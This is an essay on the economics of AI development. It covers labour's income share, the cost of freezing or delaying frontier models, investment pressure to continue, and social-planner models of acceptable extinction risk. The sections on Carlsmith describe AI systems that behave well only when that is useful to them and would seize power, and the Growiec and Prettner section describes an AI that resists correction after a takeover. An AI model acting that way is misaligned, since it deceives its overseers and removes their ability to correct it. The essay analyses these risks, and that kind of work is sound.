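Workers may be getting a smaller share of the economy's income. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production, in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Labour's share was falling long before chatbots existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

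The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from hires that employers never made, so it is hard to identify who lost out. The report names AI only as a possible cause.

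Research on young workers gives reason for the same caution. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes one study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another study found a similar fall in Denmark, but the fall was no larger at firms that had adopted AI.

Larger effects could widen the gaps among workers as well as between workers and shareholders. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three futures up to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations are unemployed. Wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher.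 Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, on a different measure from the one used for the 49.6% above.

### The total and the addition

Most of the figures so far describe the total value of AI, meaning what people would lose if it disappeared. The survey question about giving up every AI tool measures this. Someone deciding whether to build a stronger model should weigh the added risk against a smaller amount, the added value, which is how much better off people would be with the new model than with the ones they already have. For example, better hurricane forecasts are a reason to keep a hurricane model, but they alone are not a reason to train a more capable general-purpose system.

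A new model can also be worth much more to its developer than the improvement is worth to users. A model that is slightly better than its rivals may win over their customers and earn billions, even if those customers would have been almost as happy with the models they already used.

All of AI's total value today was once added value, so the distinction between the two does not settle the matter in favour of stopping. If developers had stopped building more capable models in October 2025, the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index would have stayed at about 2.5%, apart from any gains from using it more skilfully.

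### An illustration: withdraw, freeze or delay

We can use the model by Korinek and colleagues to roughly compare three ways to stop. The model calculates AI's contribution to productivity by multiplying three numbers: the share of work that AI can affect (its reach), the share of that work in which people use it (adoption), and the gain on each task. For mid-2026, they put reach at 14% and adoption at 10%. With a gain of 0.30, the lowest of their three assumptions, AI contributes about 0.4% of output.

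The table shows the same multiplication for 2030. Withdrawing all AI sets adoption to zero. Freezing the frontier keeps reach and the gain per task at their mid-2026 levels, while adoption grows as it does in each scenario. If the next model is delayed by a year, reach and the gain per task in 2030 equal the scenario's 2029 values.

| Illustration: AI's contribution in 2030, % of output | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
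|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.2 | 5.4 | 24 |
| Delay the next model by a year | 1.1 | 4.2 | 17 |
| Freeze the frontier, spread present models | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Withdraw all AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, for example, continuing brings reach to 30%, adoption to 40% and the gain to 0.45, which multiply to 5.4%. The paper's own GDP forecasts are higher, at 1.6%, 8.3% and 32%, partly because the full model lets investment respond. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came close to the substantial scenario. In that scenario, a year's delay would cost a $30 trillion economy about $360 billion in 2030, and a freeze would cost it about $1 trillion.

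How much economic gain a freeze gives up depends almost entirely on what one expects from stronger AI. If change is modest, a freeze keeps about 70% of the gain, so people who think AI is an ordinary technology have little economic reason to oppose one. If change is extreme, a freeze gives up more than 80% of the gain. But AI that can do half of all cognitive work is also much more likely to be near the danger threshold, so continuing may be most dangerous in the scenario where a freeze gives up the most.

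The figures in the freeze row are probably too low, because Korinek and colleagues measure AI's current reach by the tasks people already use Claude for, and people will find more. Their higher figures for 2030 come from ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly do. Karger and colleagues describe those ratings as covering what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do with supporting software. If present models can reach 30% of work, a freeze would leave a contribution of 4.2% in the middle column, about the same as a one-year delay. None of these numbers includes the value of using AI at home, which makes up much of the consumer surplus and would remain after a freeze but not after a withdrawal.

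### How much present models could still bring

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked what the world would lose if frontier training stopped but everything else continued. Under this pause, people could still adjust existing models slightly, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them better. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of the question.

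The nearest estimates come from economists who asked what AI with roughly the abilities of a few years ago would do as it spread. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, so more than half of the eventual gain would come after 2035. Among the other estimates that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu expects about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect between 0.5 and 1.3. Over ten years, the lowest of these rates would raise productivity by less than 1% and the highest by about 14%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures may understate what current models could do.

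Slow adoption strengthens the case for a freeze. The economist Charles Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. If AI takes even a fraction of that time, companies and hospitals could spend years learning to use models whose faults are already partly known, and researchers would have those years to work on alignment. Many people in the industry want something like this. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that almost everyone who signed a July 2026 letter from AI company employees on pacing development wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence.

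Some dangers would remain under a freeze. People could still hand over so much work to existing systems that they gradually lost their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Better supporting software could also make existing models more capable. Developers could no longer recover their costs by getting ahead of competitors, but they would not have to pay to train the next model.

### The case that the largest gains need stronger systems

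AI's effect on scientific research may matter more than the spread of today's models through offices. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* agreed that this effect had the most potential to raise growth. A new drug or battery benefits everyone who uses it from then on, whereas a better chatbot saves an hour once. Jones imagines billions of virtual research assistants working 100 times as fast as people, and suggests that much faster growth could bring cures for cancer and heart disease.

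Research has many steps, and the ones AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can go. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five of analysis and five of trials. AI that did the analysis instantly would cut the total to five years, after which better analysis would save no more time. For this reason, Korinek and colleagues find that faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. They regard this as a lower bound because their model stops in 2030 and leaves out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

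By the same reasoning, some stronger systems would be far more valuable than others. Once AI does the analysis, the next large gain goes to whoever can shorten the trials, perhaps with robots or with simulations good enough to replace some patients. In Jones's account, growth could become explosive if machines did every research task, but automating only some of them would give a much smaller boost. Present models can't do all of this work, so a permanent freeze would give up any gains that require stronger systems.

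Most economists don't expect explosive growth even from very capable AI. Karger and colleagues asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, about one percentage point more than the median forecast without that assumption. An extra percentage point of growth each year would make the economy about a fifth larger after two decades. The forecasts varied much more when respondents had to assume rapid progress, and they disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive.

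## How economic value becomes pressure to continue

People act on their expectations about AI's value long before anyone knows whether those expectations are right. Companies sign leases, borrow and reorganise their staff because they expect gains, which makes it more expensive to stop. Governments come to count on the investment, and the people who build AI tie their savings and reputations to the technology.

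### Money promised in advance

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases. Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier. Meta accounted for over $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that have not yet begun. Bloomberg's count consists of $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The count includes some unrelated items, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, but leaves out existing leases and debts (凤凰网, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, 2026).

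The total makes the pressure look more immediate than it is, because some of the leases run for 30 years. If all of them did, the rent would average about $43 billion a year, far less than the $828 billion that five technology companies may spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the biggest spenders' operations no longer bring in enough cash to pay for their new buildings and equipment. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, now have negative free cash flow. Oracle's turned negative first. The company expects it to be positive again in 2028 and wants suppliers and customers to bear more of the early cost.

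Spending commitments that a company can't cancel make a project cheaper to continue. Suppose a project will cost $10 billion and bring in $8 billion. It isn't worth starting, but once a company owes $6 billion of the cost whether or not it continues, it needs to spend only $4 billion more to collect the $8 billion.

Debt also makes gambling more attractive to shareholders. Suppose a company owes $100 billion and has assets worth $80 billion, so its shareholders would get nothing if it closed today. Launching a risky product would give it an even chance of ending up with assets worth $140 billion or nothing. The gamble lowers the expected value of its assets to $70 billion but raises the shareholders' expected payoff from zero to $20 billion, because the lenders bear the loss if the product fails.

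Anthropic is nowhere near that position, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It has $131 billion in hand. The rest has to come from growth or from investors who expect growth, which gives Anthropic another reason to keep producing new models.

A freeze on stronger models would threaten these plans less than a withdrawal of all AI, because data centres could keep running existing models for paying customers. Their owners' losses would depend on how much of the new capacity they need for training or for future models. Bloomberg's count doesn't separate these uses.

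### The share falls of autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its October record. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in market value. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) links the fall to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier, which led investors to expect tougher scrutiny of AI and slower construction of data centres.

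Those fears explain only part of the $2.5 trillion fall. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also mentions higher interest rates, doubts about the return on AI spending and the size of the earlier gains. The full amount therefore can't be treated as the market's estimate of what slower building would cost shareholders, or as a measure of how hard they might fight it.

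The smaller companies that rent out computing power, known as neoclouds, are the most exposed. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% that day and Nebius's 15%, and both companies had lost at least half their value since early October. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Alphabet could probably survive a year's pause because it has advertising income, but a neocloud that had borrowed to build might not, and its lenders would lose money too.

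### Dependence on AI

A company that has just adopted AI can go back to its old methods fairly easily. Going back gets harder once managers have rewritten procedures around AI and stopped hiring people who know the old ones. Suppose AI saves a company $10 million a year. If the company gives up AI soon after adopting it, it loses those annual savings. If it gives up AI later, it might also have to spend $30 million on recruiting and training people to do the work again.

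In a scenario of substantial change, the model by Korinek and colleagues roughly estimates that the annual loss from withdrawing all AI from a $30 trillion economy would rise from $120 billion in mid-2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2030. These figures exclude the cost of restoring the old methods.

There is less evidence of dependence today. Half of the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed would have given up AI for a month for about $11, which doesn't suggest they had reorganised their lives around it. Employers may depend on AI more. If it explains part of the shortfall in American white-collar hiring, employers who gave it up would have to fill some of those jobs.

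Dependence on an AI system matters most when developers find a serious fault in it after it is already in use, though dependence alone doesn't give anyone a reason to build a stronger model. A hospital that runs its records and admissions on one model can't switch it off as easily as a shop can take a faulty toy off its shelves, so its managers would press the developer for a quick repair. They could move to a competitor's model instead, unless similar training had given it the same fault.

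### Growth, lobbying and rival states

The $828 billion of planned spending equals nearly 3% of a $30 trillion economy, though it adds less than that to American output because companies build partly abroad and import many of the chips. A government that halted construction would see the damage within months, and it would extend beyond technology companies. Shares in GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell about 6% on 5 November. But if the halt prevented a catastrophe, the government might get little credit, because nobody would have seen the catastrophe.

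The companies that would lose from a halt are few and rich, so they can easily organise against it. The public is usually at a disadvantage in such contests because each person has little at stake. With extinction, each person has a lot at stake, since even a 1% chance of it is a large expected loss. But only people who believe in the danger will pressure their representatives over it.

Opposition that has little to do with misalignment could also slow AI development. Voters "overwhelmingly rejected data centers" in November, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). An investment manager interviewed for The Korea Times' story expected more resistance because of the strain on power and water supplies.

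Rivalry between states, by contrast, pushes each to hurry towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) for fear that another will gain a decisive advantage. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately regard AGI as a potential military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre thinks the governments are mistaken, because AGI would take power for itself instead of giving it to whoever built it, and more limited tools could provide the benefits.

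Governments' private views are hard to check, and some people may cite the rivalry with China because it is a convenient reason to keep building AI. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that AI researchers did not give competition with China as their reason when OpenAI began. They also think that anyone who dreaded both a Chinese and an American superintelligence would at least suggest a treaty. Even if the argument began as an excuse, it can still persuade legislators.

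### Why a company might deploy a system it does not fully trust

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in some detail how pressures like these could lead to a disastrous decision. He starts with a good reason to expect the opposite, which is that people usually avoid a technology they can't make safe. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly, and a cleaning robot that killed its owners' cats wouldn't sell.

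Carlsmith accepts that obvious faults will keep a system off the market. The danger comes from systems that behave well whenever that is useful to them, because they may be much easier to build than properly aligned ones and customers will want them just as much. A company deciding whether to deploy such a system has to estimate how likely it is to be aligned, and what the company would gain or lose in either case. The possible gains include profit, power, prestige and the chance to cure diseases. Some of these may arrive even if the system is misaligned, since it could do useful work for a while before causing harm, and the company may expect to contain any trouble.

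An invented example shows how external costs affect the decision to deploy a model. A company thinks its new model has a 95% chance of being aligned, in which case it will earn $10 billion. If the model is misaligned, the company will earn nothing, lose $40 billion in lawsuits and cancelled contracts, and cause $1 trillion of harm to other people. The company's expected gain from deployment, in billions of dollars, is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. Subtracting the expected harm to others, which is $50 billion, gives an overall expected loss of $42.5 billion.

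Six months of further testing would cost the company $2 billion in lost sales and have a 50% chance of detecting a misaligned model. The tests would be worth $26 billion to everyone together but only 0.05 × 0.5 × $40 billion, or $1 billion, to the company, so it skips them.

The example doesn't require anyone to be malicious, stupid or even in a race, though a competitor close behind would make the six months more expensive. But it assumes that the company survives the disaster. If misalignment could also kill the people in charge, they would have a personal reason to be careful. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough, partly because any single deployment may add only a little to the danger, and because people have often risked their lives for power, glory or scientific discovery.

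To show how tempting powerful AI could be despite its risks, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory and solve problems in exchange for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of both. If a pandemic began, they could quickly design a vaccine. They could also win someone a Senate race or a war. Some people would use them despite the risk, and those who refused would start losing to those who didn't. As people relied on the chimpanzees in more places, the animals would have more opportunities to take control.

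The thought experiment makes it believable that people would go ahead even if they suspected the outcome would be disastrous. It assumes that the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance, so it isn't evidence of how likely AI systems are to do so. Carlsmith sees a sobering precedent in climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions remained a problem decades later. Carlsmith also lists ways in which AI might differ, including that its harms could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused them.

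### Money, optimism and half-belief

Employees of AI companies also have a financial reason to continue development. Stock-based pay and donation matching for employees cost Anthropic about $3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Employees who hold shares would lose money if their company slowed down alone, and even those who plan to give all the money away have a reason to want a high share price. They would also have some influence over the decision to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created to protect its public mission.

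Money hasn't kept everyone quiet, as Coxon's resignation and the employees' letter on pacing development show, and it may not be the main reason others stay. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe what a purely financial explanation would look like. A researcher at OpenAI thinks that the company will destroy the world whether or not they work there, and that Google would do it if OpenAI closed, so they may as well take the large salary and enjoy the status. Elon Musk made a similar argument in 2025, saying that AI was happening with or without him and that he would "rather be a participant".

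Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is "somewhat overdoing things". They think most developers are behaving much as other people have around danger, partly because they have got used to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. Engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, so even Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit.

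Anaesthetists made a similar mistake when, for more than two decades, they tolerated a death rate over a hundred times today's because it was low by the standards of medicine at the time. They had plenty of safety research. Simple monitoring standards later brought the rate down.

Optimism also adds to the pressure to continue. Founders of bold companies tend to overestimate their chances, and clever people can become attached to a favourite solution. For example, Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes, promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for many illnesses, including cancer and heart disease. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge but puts the chance of any setback at no more than 20%.

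They also suspect that many developers only half believe their own warnings. They quote someone who said, before starting a leading AI company, that AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there will be great companies." They hear no grief or horror in the remark, and guess that people who talked this way wanted to sound visionary and didn't expect their own friends to die. They add that the people who fully believed in the danger didn't start AI companies.

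These are guesses about other people's minds by Yudkowsky and Soares, who are two of those people's strongest critics but spoke to many of them before the companies existed. Amodei may be calm for another reason. Someone who thinks that others will build superintelligence anyway could accept a risk of 10% or more in the hope of reducing it, without being used to danger or only half believing in it. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company supports pacing development across the industry but won't do it alone.

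Both explanations can be true, because in Carlsmith's calculation incentives affect what a company gains or loses, while optimism affects how likely it thinks a disaster is. If the model in the example really had a 30% chance of being misaligned, deploying it would cost the company an expected $5 billion. A company that believed the chance was 5% would deploy it and harm itself as well as everyone else.

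The difference affects which remedies might help. Heavier liability would change the decision of a company that understood the danger and was ignoring other people's losses, but it would have little effect on a company whose executives were sure nothing would go wrong. That company might need stricter engineering standards, or someone else to estimate the risk. Money can also encourage optimism, because investors are more likely to fund a founder who expects to succeed.

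### Pressures in the other direction

Some commercial pressures favour caution. Customers want systems that follow instructions and don't cheat, so part of the work of making AI safer pays for itself. Carlsmith gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that knew a lot about medicine but rarely gave useful answers without careful prompting, because OpenAI had trained it to predict text rather than to help users. But customers reward only the behaviour they can see. A developer can sell a model without understanding how it works inside, and Carlsmith points out that this lack of understanding doesn't stop the developer from training a bigger one.

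Accidents can also be very expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first but haven't abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market punish those who try. Carlsmith mentions drug companies to warn against assuming that competition must lead to recklessness.

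Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so even one valued at $1.4 trillion would treat a $10 trillion disaster much like a $1.4 trillion one, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of the systems made most dangerous by their combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Victims would not have to prove negligence. This could make companies more careful about accidents that people survive, and might lead them to build more limited systems.

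Companies must tell investors about the risks to their business, and Anthropic did so at length. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of its prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic acknowledges that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company tells the public little about the risks they face, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to them. Unlike investors, who can decline to buy shares after reading the warnings, the public cannot opt out of these risks.

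The warnings don't seem to have deterred investors. On 4 December, Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record while the Nasdaq fell 2.4%, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (梁, 2026). The Nasdaq fell on news that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, after a lukewarm response to its latest model. On that day, at least, investors were choosing between AI companies more than they were turning against AI.

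Falling share prices can slow development even when nobody is thinking about safety. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that shares in chipmakers fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had done so in two consecutive months. A neocloud can afford fewer data centres when its shares fall and lenders ask for higher interest. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. Microsoft was reportedly tightening its oversight of some projects by smaller suppliers.

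If developers had less money for computing, they would probably train the most capable models later, which would give alignment researchers more time. But the shortage of money could also make developers less careful. A company that has missed its revenue target and needs to reassure its lenders has less to spend on safety tests and more reason to release its next model early.

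## Weighing growth against the risk of extinction

Even without investors or rivals, somebody would still have to decide how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for faster growth. Economists usually study such choices by imagining a social planner, a single decision-maker who wants the best outcome for everybody. Jones (2023) used two simple models in *The A.I. Dilemma* to work out what this planner should do.

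### How long to run the AI

In the first model, a society has an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year for as long as it runs. Each year it runs, it also has a 1% chance of killing everyone, given that it hasn't already done so. This chance is called the hazard rate. The planner chooses only how many years to run the AI. To simplify the math, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year. Growth of 10% is five times the American average of the past 150 years, and Jones chose it to be generous about AI's usefulness.

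Comparing growth with survival requires an exchange rate between them. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which comes to $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio the value of a year of life, v:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is consumption, u(c) is the satisfaction, or utility, from living for a year at that level, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. Being dead has a utility of zero.

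Let g be the growth rate and δ the hazard rate. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT). Expected welfare is therefore proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)). Running the AI slightly longer loses utility at the rate δ × u(c), because everyone might die, and gains it at the rate g × c × u′(c), because the survivors are richer. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

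δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), which rearranges to v(c) = g/δ

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out because they multiply the gains and the losses equally.

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate, g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, v, is only 6 today, so the planner starts the AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and v rises, and the planner stops when v reaches 10. With a 2% hazard rate, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts. The break-even hazard rate is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%. Jones thinks the true hazard rate could easily be either 1% or 2%, and nobody can currently tell which, even though the two rates lead to opposite decisions.

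How long the planner runs the AI depends on risk aversion (γ), a number for how fast extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Measuring c in multiples of today's consumption and setting v to 6 today, the formulas for v are 6 + ln c, 7c − 1 and 6.5c² − 0.5. The planner stops when they equal 10:

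| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In the first row, the planner accepts a one in three chance of human extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. By comparison, American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At γ = 2, the planner chooses a rise in consumption of only 57%.

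The 40-year result also depends on the assumption that all growth ends when the AI stops. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, let the economy keep growing at 2% a year without AI, which gives people less reason to accept the risk for more growth. The extension also spread the risk over time. With γ just above 1, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, which lowered the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

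Poorer people have more to gain from growth. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. At a 2% hazard rate, that person would want to run the AI for about five years, while the average American would not want to start it. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Jones's research institute at Stanford, Jones says that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more risk. Jones also worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be less risk-averse than the average person. Because everyone faces the same extinction risk, whoever decides whether to run the AI applies their own γ to the whole world.

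### A single gamble

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-off risk. The planner either adopts the AI permanently, with some chance that everybody dies at once, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth rises to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite immediately, an extreme version of what some people call the singularity. In some cases AI also halves mortality, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. Jones then calculates the cutoff, the largest one-off risk that the planner should accept:

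| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much consumption rises. If the economy would not grow otherwise, the planner would accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%, to move from 6 to 7. But growth of 2% a year would bring people much of the way to 7 without AI, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%.

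The same formula explains the small difference between 10% growth and infinite consumption. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% mortality rate. Total utility over all future years is then 325 without AI, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite consumption. The cutoff for 10% growth is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

At γ = 1 utility has no upper bound, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. The cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk have changed since the working paper. In slides from October 2025, Jones gives a cutoff of 2% or less for γ = 2 or 3 when AI does not lengthen lives.

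Longer lives make a much larger difference because they add years instead of making each year slightly more comfortable. With 10% growth and half the mortality, total utility at γ = 2 is 458, so the cutoff is 29%. Growth contributes little to this, since by the same formula halving mortality without any extra growth would justify a risk of 26%.

Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease can therefore accept a large risk even if they wouldn't take reckless risks for money. But the model assumes that mortality never improves without AI. If ordinary medicine would also halve mortality, but 50 years later than AI would, the cutoff would fall from 29% to about 20%.

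### Giving the future more weight

Discounting the future less makes the planner more cautious if AI doesn't lengthen lives, and less cautious if it does. Without longer lives, at γ = 2, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. This is because ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off as infinite consumption would, so AI brings only a temporary advantage, while extinction would eliminate all future welfare.

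If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%. The weight on each future year then shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it, so the whole future counts for as much as 182 undiscounted years without AI and 2,000 with it. Even with a 90% risk of losing everything, adopting AI has an expected value of 200 years, still more than the 182 without it.

This result relies on counting the extra people. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. Jones also tried a version with a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population only once. The planner then accepts a risk of up to 50%. If only people alive now count (a person-affecting view) and there is no discounting, the formula gives about 52% for γ = 2, 10% growth and half the mortality.

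In these models, caring about future generations makes someone more cautious if ordinary progress would eventually bring the same benefits as AI, but not if only AI can bring them.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will be developed and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He compares this with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year if the spending eliminated the risk.

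Jones built a model in which the effect of spending on extinction risk varies. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Caring about one future generation the size of the present one raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

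Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effect of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The baseline figure looks too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 per person (0.25% of $10 million) but costs $85,000. The full ten-year programme would cost about $134,000 per person for a reduction worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model measures spending as a share of ten years' output but the value of life in single years of consumption. With matching units, people in the baseline case should spend nothing.

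Large spending could still be worthwhile if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. If the risk is 5% and spending is as effective as in the baseline case, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 3.75%, a reduction worth $125,000 per person.

Jones considers a smaller sum, $100 billion or a third of 1% of American GDP, much easier to justify. That is about $280 per person, so at $10 million a life it would be worth spending if it reduced the risk by only 0.003 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, but the required reduction is small. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

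In a talk in August 2025, Jones suggested another way to reduce the risk: concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. This fits the second model well, because the planner accepts large risks almost entirely for the sake of longer lives. If narrow systems could provide most of the medical benefits, growth would be the main remaining reason to accept the risk of a general system, and the cutoff for growth at γ = 2 is only about 5%.

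### Extinction after a takeover

Both of Jones's papers treat extinction as a one-off event. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what happens if AI takes over society's important decisions and the disaster comes later. The AI might be misaligned from the start and cause extinction immediately, or it might begin with the right goals but resist correction when circumstances change or people find a mistake in those goals.

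In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The planner would accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it were below 0.28%. If extinction were inevitable, the planner would want at least 196 years of prosperity first. With a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance that an AI resistant to correction would destroy humanity 50 years later. If the hazard rate kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never adopt the AI.

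Risk aversion matters even more here than in Jones's models. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction falls from 45% at γ = 1 to about one in 87,000 at γ = 2.

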